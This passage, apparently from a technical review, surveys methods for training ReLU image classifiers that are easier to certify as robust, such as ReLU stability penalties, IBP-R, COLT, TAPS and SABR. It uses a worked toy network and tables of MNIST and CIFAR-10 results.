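| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 95.12% → 95.13% | 278 → 101 | 6.4 s → 0.5 s | 91.58% → 94.33% |
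| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 93.14% → 93.14% | 198 → 108 | 9.4 s → 1.1 s | 86.45% → 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 91.64% → 92.05% | 161 → 102 | 11.8 s → 2.8 s | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 51.58% → 49.92% | 360 → 234 | 21.8 s → 13.5 s | 45.53% → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 31.28% → 26.78% | 666 → 54 | 82.9 s → 22.3 s | 7.09% → 20.27% |

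On MNIST, verification became 4 to 13 times faster, and standard accuracy fell by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10, the speedup was smaller and standard accuracy fell further. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the penalty lowered standard accuracy by 3.5 points and raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points.

In the 8/255 row, the penalty nearly tripled certified accuracy but may have made the network less robust. Without the penalty, the true robust accuracy was between 7.09% and 31.28%. With it, the verifier's counterexamples show that the true figure was at most 22.74%.

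Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than the penalty allows. This fits the results of an improved version of Wong and Kolter's method, which reached 68.28% standard and 53.89% certified accuracy at 2/255, although its network may have been larger. At 8/255, the same method certified 21.78% of images, about as many as with the stability penalty, but its standard accuracy was only 28.67%.

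Larger networks were still hard to verify. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a six-layer network trained with the stability penalty had 93.25% accuracy under PGD, but the verifier proved only 59.60% of the first 1,000 images robust, compared with 80.68% for the smaller network. About 250 of the larger network's ReLUs were still unstable, and this time training had used plain interval bounds to save memory.

### Distances to the nearest boundary

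The same goal has a geometric version. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and inside a region no ReLU switches between active and inactive. The margin is therefore linear there, which makes distances easy to compute. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, used two of them. For the ℓ∞ ball they are

d_B = min over neurons j of |h_j| / ‖∇h_j‖₁ and d_D = min over rivals k of z_k / ‖∇z_k‖₁.

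The first is the distance to the nearest point where a ReLU switches. The second is the distance to the decision boundary, assuming the margins stay linear all the way there. The denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes, since moving every coordinate by δ can change a linear function by at most δ times that sum.

If the input is correctly classified, no perturbation smaller than both distances can change the prediction. If d_D is the smaller distance, the linear assumption holds up to the decision boundary, so d_D is the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

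On the tiny network, h1 switches at a distance of 1.0/2 = 0.5 and h2 at 0.2/2 = 0.1, so d_B = 0.1. The margin is 0.6 and its slopes add up to 2, so d_D = 0.3. The guarantee covers only a radius of 0.1, though the network is actually robust up to 0.3. In ordinary networks the regions are so small that guarantees of this kind are practically worthless, so Croce and colleagues trained the network to have larger ones. Their maximum margin regulariser is

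R = max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where γ_B and γ_D are target distances. With both set to 0.2, the tiny network pays a penalty of 0.5 because h2 switches too close to the input, and nothing for the decision boundary. In practice the penalty averages over several of the nearest boundaries, so that each update moves more than one of them.

Pushing the region boundaries away makes ReLUs stable near the training points. Croce and colleagues tested how much this contributes by comparing the full penalty with a version that kept only the decision-boundary term, this time measuring Euclidean distances. On a one-layer MNIST network, an attack needed an average perturbation of 1.69 in both cases, but the distance that a verifier could guarantee was 0.69 with the full penalty, about twice the 0.35 without the region term.

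The regulariser also greatly reduced verification time. For an MNIST network with ordinary training, a complete verifier spent almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and settled about 1% of them. With the regulariser, the verifier took 35 to 79 minutes, depending on the penalty's weight, and settled at least 99.3%.

Adding PGD training improved the results further. On the network design that Xiao and colleagues used, the combination certified 96.4% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1, compared with 94.33% for the stability penalty. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was nearly equal, but the combination had higher standard accuracy, at 64.6% compared with 61.1%. Croce and colleagues tested on 1,000 images and accepted a proof from either of two verifiers, so small differences between the two sets of results don't mean much.

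*Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) measures the distance from an input to the surfaces where a verifier's bounds equal zero. The verifier uses a linear relaxation to compute a linear lower bound on each margin, so these surfaces are flat, and they form an envelope around the input. Any point inside the envelope has the same classification as the input, provided it also lies in the ball for which the verifier computed the bounds.

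The tiny network's linear bound is 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.35. It equals 0.5 at the original input and its slopes add up to 2, so the surface where it reaches zero is 0.25 away, outside the ball of radius 0.2. Computing the bound for ε = 0.3 loosens the relaxation and moves the surface in to a distance of 0.2. An ordinary linear verifier would fail at ε = 0.3, but the envelope still proves robustness up to 0.2.

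The penalty has the same shape as before:

R = Σ max(0, 1 − d_i/γ),

summed over the few nearest surfaces. It drops to zero once a surface is far enough away, which avoids regularising the network more than necessary. The version with adversarial training keeps the surfaces where they are but measures the distances from the example that PGD found. From the tiny network's worst point, (0.4, 0.2), the distance is only 0.05.

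On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this version reached 73.34% standard and 52.13% certified accuracy. Wong and Kolter's method certified almost the same share of images, 52.00%, but its standard accuracy was 60.73%. But the advantage depended on the radius. On MNIST, the envelope penalty did slightly better than CROWN-IBP at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 and slightly worse at 0.3. At 0.4, CROWN-IBP certified 81.42%, and the two envelope variants 79.88% and 78.98%. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that linear bounds are accurate in a small ball because most ReLUs are stable, while in a large one the bounds are loose and the training loss is hard to optimise.

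### IBP-R: a larger attack and smaller triangles

Complete verifiers had improved a great deal by the time De Palma, Bunel and colleagues designed a training method, IBP-R, around them in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022). IBP-R is based on the idea that a network is easier to verify if it is robust by a wide margin, which can absorb some looseness in the bounds, and if the relaxation fits the network closely.

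To get the wide margin, IBP-R runs PGD over a ball with a radius 1.6 to 2.1 times as large as the ε that the verifier will use. To improve the fit, it penalises the area of the triangle that a linear relaxation draws around each unstable ReLU. The triangle has corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so its base is −l and its height is u. The area is

½ · max(−l, 0) · max(u, 0),

which is zero for a stable neuron. The complete loss is

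L = (1 − κ) · [ L_adv(cε) + ρ · Σ ½ · max(−l, 0) · max(u, 0) ] + κ · L(x, y) + λ · Σ |θ_i|.

Here c is the enlargement factor, and the last term is an ℓ1 penalty. Ordinary interval bound propagation over the enlarged ball gives the limits l and u with little computation. As in IBP training, κ falls from 1 to 0 while the radius grows from 0 to its final value. In these experiments the transition took three quarters of the training.

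IBP-R also has an optional feature called masking, which drops the area penalty for any training image on which the attack succeeds. If the network is not robust on an image, a verifier only has to find a counterexample, and tight bounds don't help with that. On the tiny network with c = 1.6, the attack covers a radius of 0.32 and finds a margin of −0.04, so masking would drop the penalty even though the network is robust within the original ball.

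De Palma and colleagues tested IBP-R on CIFAR-10 and compared it with published results. They measured the IBP-R networks' accuracy under attack using a PGD variant with momentum, whereas the earlier papers used PGD.

| ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.19% | 66.39% | 61.97% |
| 2/255 | IBP-R with masking | 78.22% | 66.28% | 61.69% |
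| 2/255 | ReLU stability penalty | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 59.72% | 53.97% |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.43% | 31.89% | 27.87% |
| 8/255 | IBP-R with masking | 52.74% | 32.78% | 27.55% |
| 8/255 | ReLU stability penalty | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 54.50% | 34.26% | 30.50% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, IBP-R beat CROWN-IBP by eight points of certified accuracy and almost seven points of standard accuracy, with a network about an eighth as large. It also matched COLT, which attacks layer by layer inside the verifier's relaxation, in less than a third of the training time.

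At 8/255 it fell behind the methods that train on verified bounds, including the IBP training of Shi and colleagues, which certified 34.42%. De Palma and colleagues conjecture that larger networks would narrow this gap. Masking made little difference at 2/255, but at 8/255 it raised standard accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered certified accuracy by 0.3 points. However, the masked networks also had slightly different settings.

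Better training explains only part of IBP-R's 16-point lead over the ReLU stability penalty at 2/255. A 2022 branch-and-bound verifier had up to 30 minutes per image to check IBP-R's networks, while a 2018 solver had two minutes per image for the older networks. The researchers also chose IBP-R's settings using the test images, which is common in this literature but makes the results a little optimistic.

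In a separate test of these networks on correctly classified images, the best branching strategy still timed out on 5.7% of images at 2/255 and 12.6% at 8/255. That strategy, also new in the paper, chooses which ReLU to split using the height of the triangle at h = 0 and the neuron's weight in the current bound, so the triangle's geometry guides both the training and the search for a proof.

### Which verifiers benefit

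The tiny network shows what an area penalty can achieve. With limits of −0.2 and 0.6, the triangle of h2 has an area of 0.06. Suppose training adds 0.2 to h2 and 0.2 to the output:

h2 = x1 − x2 + 0.2, z = ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2).

The margin on the original input is still 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the smallest margin in the ball is still 0.2. But h2 now ranges from 0 to 0.8, so it is stable.

| | Before | After |
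|---|---|---|
| Triangle area of h2 | 0.06 | 0 |
| True minimum of the margin | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lower limit from the linear relaxation | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lower limit from IBP | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The network is now linear throughout the ball, so the linear bound becomes exact and a complete verifier would have no neurons to split. The IBP bound does not change, because IBP still subtracts the highest h2, 0.8, from the lowest h1, 0.6. Stabilising a neuron does not make IBP account for the inputs that h1 and h2 share.

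Training on the IBP bound fixed this by shrinking the second neuron's weight, but the network then misclassified the point (0.9, 0.05) from the other class. With the stability penalty, that point keeps its correct margin of −0.10. The penalty can be this mild because it leaves more work to the verifier.

Real networks show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues checked each of their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three verifiers:

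| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified by IBP | Certified by linear relaxation | Certified by complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 72.96% | 0.00% | 14.64% | 11.50% |
| PGD and maximum margin penalty | 64.64% | 0.00% | 40.09% | 45.80% |
| PGD and envelope penalty | 73.34% | 0.00% | 42.28% | 52.13% |
| IBP | 53.26% | 32.42% | 38.19% | 41.20% |

IBP certified no images for either network trained with a geometric penalty, even though the envelope network in the table had trained on quick-to-compute linear bounds inspired by IBP. The complete verifier certified about half. A complete verifier with enough time can prove everything a linear one can, so the complete verifier's lower figure in the first row must come from timeouts or a different choice of images. The IBP network's results are weaker than in other papers, partly because Liu and colleagues computed its bounds for only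 part of each batch.

These penalties therefore help only when the verifier is tight, and they should become more useful as branch and bound improves. Networks trained on IBP bounds benefit less from such improvements, at least at large radii, as Gowal and colleagues' result at 8/255 showed.

### Stability penalties since 2024

*Training for Verification* (Xu et al., 2024) uses another method to make ReLUs stable, called bias shaping, which changes the bias of unstable neurons during training. Adding 0.2 to h2 in the example above is such a change. Bias shaping combines easily with other methods because it can be a separate step in the training loop.

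Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, replaced the bounds with an attack. They compare each hidden layer's values before the ReLU at the original input x and at another input x' in the ball. If the two lists of numbers point in similar directions, most neurons probably have the same sign at both inputs. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, and the loss is

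L = L(x, y) − β · min over x' of [ Σ cos(h_i(x), h_i(x'))/γ_i − KL( p(x) ‖ p(x') ) ].

A PGD-style search looks for the x' that makes the neurons' behaviour least consistent. The KL term comes from TRADES, and the factors γ_i give more weight to layers with fewer neurons. The method needs no interval arithmetic but, like any attack, it can miss an input at which a neuron switches.

Cosine similarity is also only a rough proxy for stability. On the tiny network, the least consistent input is the corner (0.4, 0.6), where the cosine is 0.923. Adding 0.2 to h2 makes every neuron stable, but the cosine only rises to 0.928.

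The method did well in experiments all the same. Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and verified them with α,β-CROWN, with two minutes per image. These are the results for the largest network, which had 1.9 million weights, at the smaller radius of 0.2:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Stable ReLUs | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| TRADES | 96.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% |
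| ReLU stability penalty | 96.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Neuron consistency | 96.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% |
| PGD and neuron consistency | 95.9% | 80.6% | 83.4% |

All five networks were about equally robust to PGD, so nearly all of the difference in certified accuracy comes from how easy they were to verify. At ε = 0.3, the verifier could not prove robustness on any image for the first four networks and proved it on 4.4% of images for the last, although more than half of the ReLUs in the consistency network were stable.

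With the ReLU stability penalty, a smaller network in the same study, about the size of the one Xiao and colleagues used, had a certified accuracy of only 3.9% at ε = 0.3, compared with the 80.68% reported in the original paper. Xiao and colleagues had also used an ℓ1 penalty, pruning and a carefully chosen penalty weight, so the later result may understate what their full method can do. When Liu and colleagues added neuron consistency to the penalty, certified accuracy rose to 79.0%.

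Adding neuron consistency to PGD training did not always help either. On that smaller network at ε = 0.2, it cut certified accuracy from 71.3% to 59.5% and accuracy under PGD by 12.8 points. It made more ReLUs stable, but the network was robust on fewer inputs, so fewer could be certified.

Another recent penalty comes from engineering, where researchers train a network to imitate a complicated process and then search for the inputs that give the best output. The search uses the same equations with 0-or-1 switches as a complete verifier, so unstable ReLUs slow it down too. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies ℓ1 regularisation for such searches because it is so widely used. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, goes further and penalises each neuron's distance to stability:

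min( max(−l, 0), max(u, 0) ).

This is the smallest shift in either limit that would make the neuron stable. For h2 it is 0.2. Unlike the tanh formula, the penalty has a slope that does not vanish for very unstable neurons, and it stops acting once a neuron is stable. It still depends on scale, as the triangle area does.

Tsay also penalises the relaxation's error directly. For a training input, a linear program finds the lowest output that the relaxation allows, and the penalty is the gap between this and the network's real output. On the tiny network, the relaxation allows a margin of 0.5 at the original input, where the true margin is 0.6, so the gap is 0.1. Solving the linear program for a single input per batch can be enough, which limits the extra computation. The penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude compared with networks trained without regularisation. But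 those networks approximated benchmark functions and planning costs and had no adversarial training, so how much the new penalties would add to PGD is an open question.

All these methods change the network, so they don't help someone who needs a proof about a network already in use. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) uses neuron stability in the verifier instead. As branch and bound divides the problem, some neurons that are unstable over the whole ball become stable within a branch. The verifier detects these neurons and treats them as linear from then on, which leaves fewer cases to split.

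## Running the attack inside the verifier's relaxation

The penalties in the previous section change the loss, but the attack still searches among real inputs. Convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT) moves the attack into the hidden layers. In *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, Balunovic and Vechev (2020) use a verifier to enclose every output that a hidden layer could produce for inputs in the perturbation ball. The attack then searches this enclosure for a point that would make the proof fail, which they call a latent adversarial example.

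Some of these points are false alarms that no real input can produce. Training on a verifier's false alarms goes back at least to Pulina and Tacchella, but COLT does it at a hidden layer.

### One layer at a time

COLT trains in stages:

1. It trains the whole network with PGD on real inputs.
2. It freezes the first layer and computes an enclosure of that layer's possible outputs for each image. PGD searches the enclosure, and the remaining layers train on the point it finds.
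3. It freezes the second layer as well, computes a new enclosure, and repeats the process until only two layers are left to train.

A five-layer network therefore needs four stages. COLT moves from ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the input, towards training on verified bounds, which maximises the loss over an enclosure of the final outputs.

If L_j is the loss at the worst point that PGD finds after layer j, the objective at stage j is

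(1 − κ) · [ L_j + ρ_j · Σ max(−l, 0) · max(u, 0) ] + κ · L_(j−1) + λ · Σ |θ_i|.

Early in each stage, κ falls from 1 to 0, so training shifts gradually from the previous attack to the new one. At the first stage, j = 0 and the ordinary loss takes the place of the previous one. The sum with l and u is an area penalty like the one in IBP-R, but it covers only the next layer to be frozen. The last stage omits the penalty.

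Each stage can have its own penalty weight, learning rate and training radius. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the training radii were 5% to 51% larger than the radius used for verification. De Palma and colleagues consider this complexity an obstacle to using COLT in practice.

### Zonotopes

The enclosures are zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + A·e, where every coordinate of e lies between −1 and 1.

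The vector c is the centre of the zonotope, and the matrix A stretches and slants a box, which in two dimensions can produce a parallelogram. Unlike the intervals of IBP, a zonotope records how neurons depend on the same inputs.

On the tiny network, the perturbation ball is x1 = 0.6 + 0.2·e1 and x2 = 0.4 + 0.2·e2. The first layer turns this into h1 = 1.0 + 0.2·e1 + 0.2·e2 and h2 = 0.2 + 0.2·e1 − 0.2·e2, with no loss of precision. The first ReLU is stable and changes nothing. The second is unstable, so the verifier encloses it between two parallel lines, 0.75·h2 and 0.75·h2 + 0.15, and adds a variable e3 for the position between them. The two ReLU outputs are then

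a1 = 1.0 + 0.2·e1 + 0.2·e2 and a2 = 0.225 + 0.15·e1 − 0.15·e2 + 0.075·e3.

The parallelogram between the lines has an area of 0.12, twice that of the triangle. h2 contributes the same amount, 0.12, to COLT's penalty, which omits the factor of ½ used in IBP-R.

PGD has to return to the allowed set after every step, which is harder in a zonotope than in a box. Clipping a1 and a2 separately to their own ranges would allow the point (0.6, 0.6), the impossible combination with a margin of −0.2 that made IBP fail. Finding the nearest point of the zonotope would avoid this, but would require solving an optimisation problem at every step.

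COLT avoids the problem by running PGD on e instead of on the neurons' values. As Li (2020), in *Provable Defense*, explains, the projection then only has to clip each coordinate of e to the range from −1 to 1. In these coordinates the tiny network's margin is

z = 0.575 + 0.05·e1 + 0.35·e2 − 0.075·e3.

One signed step of length 1 from the centre reaches e = (−1, −1, 1), where the margin is 0.1, the lowest in the zonotope.

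### Estimating the bounds

COLT also needs l and u for every neuron, to draw the lines and to compute the area penalty. A neuron's range extends on each side of its centre by the sum of the absolute values in its row of A. For h2, that sum is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

For image classifiers, A is too large to write out for every training image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and the first layer of the larger network in De Palma and colleagues' COLT experiments has 32,768 neurons, so a full matrix would have about 100 million entries. Multiplying A by a vector is much easier, because the vector can pass through the layers one at a time.

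COLT estimates the sum of the absolute values in each row of A by multiplying A by random vectors whose entries follow the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. A weighted sum of independent Cauchy numbers also follows a Cauchy distribution, with a spread equal to the sum of the absolute weights. The median absolute value of each row's output over many random vectors therefore estimates that row's sum.

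If an estimate is too small, the enclosure may leave out some real outputs. This weakens the link between training and proof, but it does not affect the certified accuracy, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

### Points that no input can produce

The tiny network is too small for COLT's full procedure, which always leaves two layers to train, but it illustrates the attack. The worst point in the zonotope is (a1, a2) = (0.6, 0.3). In the real network, only the input (0.4, 0.2) gives a1 = 0.6, and it gives a2 = 0.2, so no input can produce this point. The point's margin is 0.1 and its loss is 0.644, while the true worst-case loss is 0.598.

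Training on such a point helps make the network provably robust because the zonotope contains every output that a real input can produce. If no point in it leads to a wrong classification, the network is provably robust on that image. A latent adversarial example blocks this proof even if the network is robust. Suppose the constant in the tiny network's margin were −0.35 instead of −0.2. The lowest margin on real inputs would be 0.05, so the network would still be robust and PGD on real inputs would find no adversarial example. The latent attack would find a margin of −0.05, so the proof would fail.

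Training on the latent point also changes what the network learns. With a weight w in front of the second ReLU, lowering w by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.02 at the worst real input and by 0.03 at the latent point. Training on the latent point therefore more strongly discourages reliance on the unstable neuron, which is where the relaxation is imprecise.

A low latent loss still doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD can miss the worst point in the zonotope, just as it can in the perturbation ball. Li reports that Balunovic and Vechev saved the network after each stage and attacked every layer. The network became progressively more robust at deeper layers, but they always seemed to stay less robust than shallower ones.

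### COLT's results and the comparison with IBP-R

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% standard accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy, both more than six points above the best concurrent result.

SRI Lab at ETH Zurich warns on COLT's code page (2020) that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days and requires Gurobi, a general-purpose solver for problems with variables that must be 0 or 1.

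De Palma and colleagues later compared COLT directly with IBP-R, which attacks real inputs over an enlarged ball. They rewrote COLT in the same software framework, trained each method three times, and used the same branch-and-bound verifier for both:

| ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 78.37% | 65.66% | 61.88% | 8.5 hours |
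| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.19% | 66.39% | 61.97% | 2.6 hours |
| 8/255 | COLT | 51.94% | 31.68% | 28.73% | 2.9 hours |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.43% | 31.89% | 27.87% | 1.6 hours |

At 2/255, the difference in certified accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs. At 8/255, COLT's lead of 0.9 points is probably real, since the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.23 points. De Palma and colleagues tuned IBP-R for this experiment but kept COLT's published settings, so the comparison may slightly favour IBP-R.

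The results depended on the software as well as the method. COLT's original code took 48 hours to train the 2/255 network on the same machine, and the rewrite was 5.7 times faster. COLT's certified accuracy also rose by more than one percentage point at both radii, which De Palma and colleagues attribute mainly to their better verifier.

Searching the relaxation seems unnecessary at small radii, where IBP-R gave the same result with much less work.

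### TAPS: training both parts together

Because COLT freezes the early layers, the loss at the latent point gives them no gradient, and the latent attack cannot improve them. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) argues that these layers therefore never learn to produce tight bounds, and that the later layers only learn to tolerate loose ones. This is a little too strong, because COLT uses an area penalty to tighten each layer's relaxation before freezing it.

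TAPS splits the network into two parts and trains both at once. IBP computes a box around the first part's possible outputs, and PGD searches that box for the points that maximise the loss after passing through the second part. Using PGD for the later layers avoids much of the looseness that IBP accumulates with depth. A perfect search would still give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. PGD can fall short of the maximum, which partly offsets the looseness of the box but means the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

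TAPS attacks each rival class separately and combines the lowest margins in one loss. A single attack on the loss can end at a correctly classified point even though another point in the box is misclassified. In an MNIST test with one ReLU layer in the second part, training with single attacks gave 31.47% standard accuracy, compared with 97.94% for separate attacks.

On the tiny network, PGD finds the corner (0.6, 0.6) of the box, so it gives the same margin as IBP, −0.2. TAPS can improve on IBP only if the second part of the network contains at least one ReLU layer.

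### The gradient connector

To train the first part, TAPS needs to know how the latent point would move if the limits of the box moved. Backpropagation does not provide a useful answer, so TAPS uses a rule called the gradient connector. If the attack ends at v in a neuron's interval from l to u, the share of the gradient that passes to the lower limit is

max(0, 1 − (v − l) / (c·(u − l))).

The rule for the upper limit is the mirror image of this one. With the usual c = 0.5, a point at the lower limit passes its full gradient to that limit. A point a quarter of the way up passes half to the lower limit and none to the upper, and a point in the middle passes none to either.

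In the tiny network, the attack ends at the lower limit of a1 and the upper limit of a2. Training can therefore adjust the first layer to raise a1's lower limit and reduce a2's upper limit, which COLT's latent attack cannot do.

With c = 0, the gradient would pass only when the point lies exactly on a limit, so a tiny movement could switch it off. With c = 1, a point very near one limit would still affect the other. Mao and colleagues tested a range of values, and 0.5 fit the training objective best. The rule also assumes that moving one neuron's limits does not change the attack's position in the other neurons. Apart from the starting point, this assumption is exact for a one-step attack and approximate for longer ones.

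### A precise loss is not enough

Mao and colleagues compared several estimates of the worst-case loss with exact values from a complete verifier, using a small network and all the MNIST test images. TAPS had the smallest average error and the least variation. SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example, had a mean error about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's.

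But networks trained on the TAPS loss alone were very hard to verify. The full method therefore multiplies the TAPS loss by the IBP loss, so that the product is small if either factor is. A weight controls how strongly the TAPS gradient counts relative to the IBP gradient. These are the results on MNIST at ε = 0.3:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Average verification time |
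|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
| Both, TAPS weight 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
| Both, TAPS weight 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 15.7 s |
| Both, TAPS weight 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS loss alone | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% | 817.1 s |

The last two rows cover only the images that the verifier reached within two days, so small differences mean little, but the drop to 17.50% is far too large to dismiss. Accuracy under attack hardly changed, so the network probably remained robust but became much harder to verify. An accurate estimate of the worst-case loss is not enough to make a network's robustness provable, and TAPS still depends on IBP to tighten the bounds.

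### Accuracy and cost

STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. It finds an adversarial example first, passes only a small box around it through the first part of the network, and then runs the latent attack. Mao and colleagues compared both methods with published results. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
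|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 97.3% / 85.7% | 78.4% / 60.5% | 51.7% / 27.5% | – |
| IBP | 97.67% / 93.10% | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% | 25.92% / 17.87% |
| SABR | 98.75% / 93.40% | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% | 28.85% / 20.46% |
| TAPS | 97.94% / 93.62% | 75.09% / 61.56% | 49.76% / 35.10% | 28.34% / 20.82% |
| STAPS | 98.53% / 93.51% | 79.76% / 62.98% | 52.82% / 34.65% | 28.98% / 22.16% |

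TAPS certified more images than COLT in every shared setting, leading by almost eight points at the larger radii. Mao and colleagues credit joint training, but the two methods also used different relaxations and verifiers, and COLT's networks were smaller than the seven-layer network used for TAPS.

The latent attack added less to SABR. STAPS gained 1.7 points of certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, but less than 0.2 points on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It lost half a point on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

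TAPS needs a separate attack for every rival class, nine on CIFAR-10 and 199 on TinyImageNet. Each attack runs through only the second part of the network and can use few steps. On MNIST, one-step attacks gave a certified accuracy of 93.36%, compared with 93.62% for 20 steps. Networks trained with TAPS also take longer to verify than those trained with IBP, and on CIFAR-10 the gains in certified accuracy appeared only with a precise branch-and-bound verifier.

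TAPS and STAPS remain standard points of comparison, and Mao and colleagues include both in CTBENCH. Both methods combine IBP with adversarial training, as Melis and colleagues found all the leading methods do, while COLT uses zonotopes instead of IBP. But much simpler methods also combine the two. One in CTBENCH takes a weighted average of the PGD and IBP losses, with no split network or gradient connector.

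## Combining the adversarial loss with the verified loss

A weighted average of the adversarial and verified losses amounts to adversarial training with a penalty:

(1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_ver = L_adv + α · (L_ver − L_adv).

The penalty is the gap between the loss found by the attack and the verifier's upper bound on the loss. On the tiny network, this gap is 0.798 − 0.598 = 0.200, all of it due to loose interval bounds, so the penalty pushes training towards weights that IBP can bound more tightly. Training stays close to PGD training when α is small and becomes IBP training when α = 1.

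### When the two gradients disagree

*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (Fan and Li, 2020) treats the combination as a problem with two objectives. Its method, AdvIBP, adjusts the weights of the two losses throughout training because their gradients can conflict.

Suppose the gradients with respect to two of the network's weights are (1, 0) for the adversarial loss and (−2, 1) for the verified loss. A step against their sum, (−1, 1), lowers the verified loss but raises the adversarial loss. AdvIBP instead gives priority to one loss and removes the part of its gradient that works against the other. If the adversarial loss has priority, (1, 0) becomes (0.2, 0.4), and a small step against this lowers the adversarial loss and leaves the verified loss almost unchanged. If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, AdvIBP uses the direction that bisects the angle between them.

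Which loss gets priority depends on how close the attack came to a maximum. AdvIBP measures this with

c = ε · Σ |g_i| − Σ g_i · (x_adv,i − x_i),

where g is the gradient of the loss at the attacked input. This is the further rise in loss that the slopes at x_adv predict for the best move within the ball. On the tiny network, c is zero at (0.4, 0.2), where PGD ended, and 0.07 at (0.4, 0.4), where FGSM stopped. A low c gives priority to the adversarial loss and a high c to the verified loss. The threshold falls to zero during training, so the verified loss wins most of the later conflicts.

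AdvIBP reduced the share of images that IBP could not certify by 9.1% to 31.9% compared with using fixed, equal weights. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy was 33.43%, only slightly above CROWN-IBP's 33.06%, but its accuracy under PGD was 38.34%, compared with 34.58% for CROWN-IBP.

At 2/255, AdvIBP reached 59.39% standard and 48.34% certified accuracy, much worse than CROWN-IBP's 71.52% and 53.97%. Part of the certified gap comes from the tighter bounds used to verify the CROWN-IBP network, but the verifier has no effect on standard accuracy. Fan and Li suspected that minimising the IBP loss at a small radius takes away too much of the network's capacity. AdvIBP resolves conflicts between the gradients, but it has no simple setting that limits the overall weight of the verified loss.

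### SABR: a small box around the attacked input

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, combined attacks and bounds inside a single loss. Their method, SABR, computes interval bounds for only part of the perturbation ball:

1. It chooses a fraction λ between 0 and 1, which makes the small box's radius λε.
2. It runs an eight-step PGD attack over the full ball.
3. It moves the attacked input just far enough inward for a box of radius λε around it to fit inside the ball.
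4. It runs IBP on that box and applies cross-entropy to the resulting limits on the margins.

The box always contains the attacked input, so the SABR loss is at least as high as the adversarial loss. But the worst input may lie outside the box, so the SABR loss may not be an upper bound on L*.

On the tiny network, suppose the attack ends at (0.6, 0.2), one of the inputs with the lowest margin. With λ = 0.5, the small box has a radius of 0.1 and its centre moves to (0.6, 0.3). Inside it, h1 is at least 0.7 and h2 is at most 0.5, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0. This is halfway between the true minimum of 0.2 and the IBP bound of −0.2 for the full box.

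Halving the box can more than halve the looseness in deeper networks. For example, if a ReLU's input interval is centred on −1, its output is always zero when the interval's half-width is 1, ranges from 0 to 1 when the half-width is 2, and ranges from 0 to 3 when the half-width is 4. Doubling the half-width from 2 to 4 triples the width of the output. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output width grows faster than the input width whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones. They also observed that trained networks have more inactive ReLUs than active ones.

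The position of the box matters a great deal. The next table compares different centres for a very small box, with λ = 0.05, on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255:

| Centre of the box | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD point, moved inward | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| PGD point, not moved | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| One-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Original input | 82.5% | 27.4% |
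| Random point | 84.1% | 28.3% |

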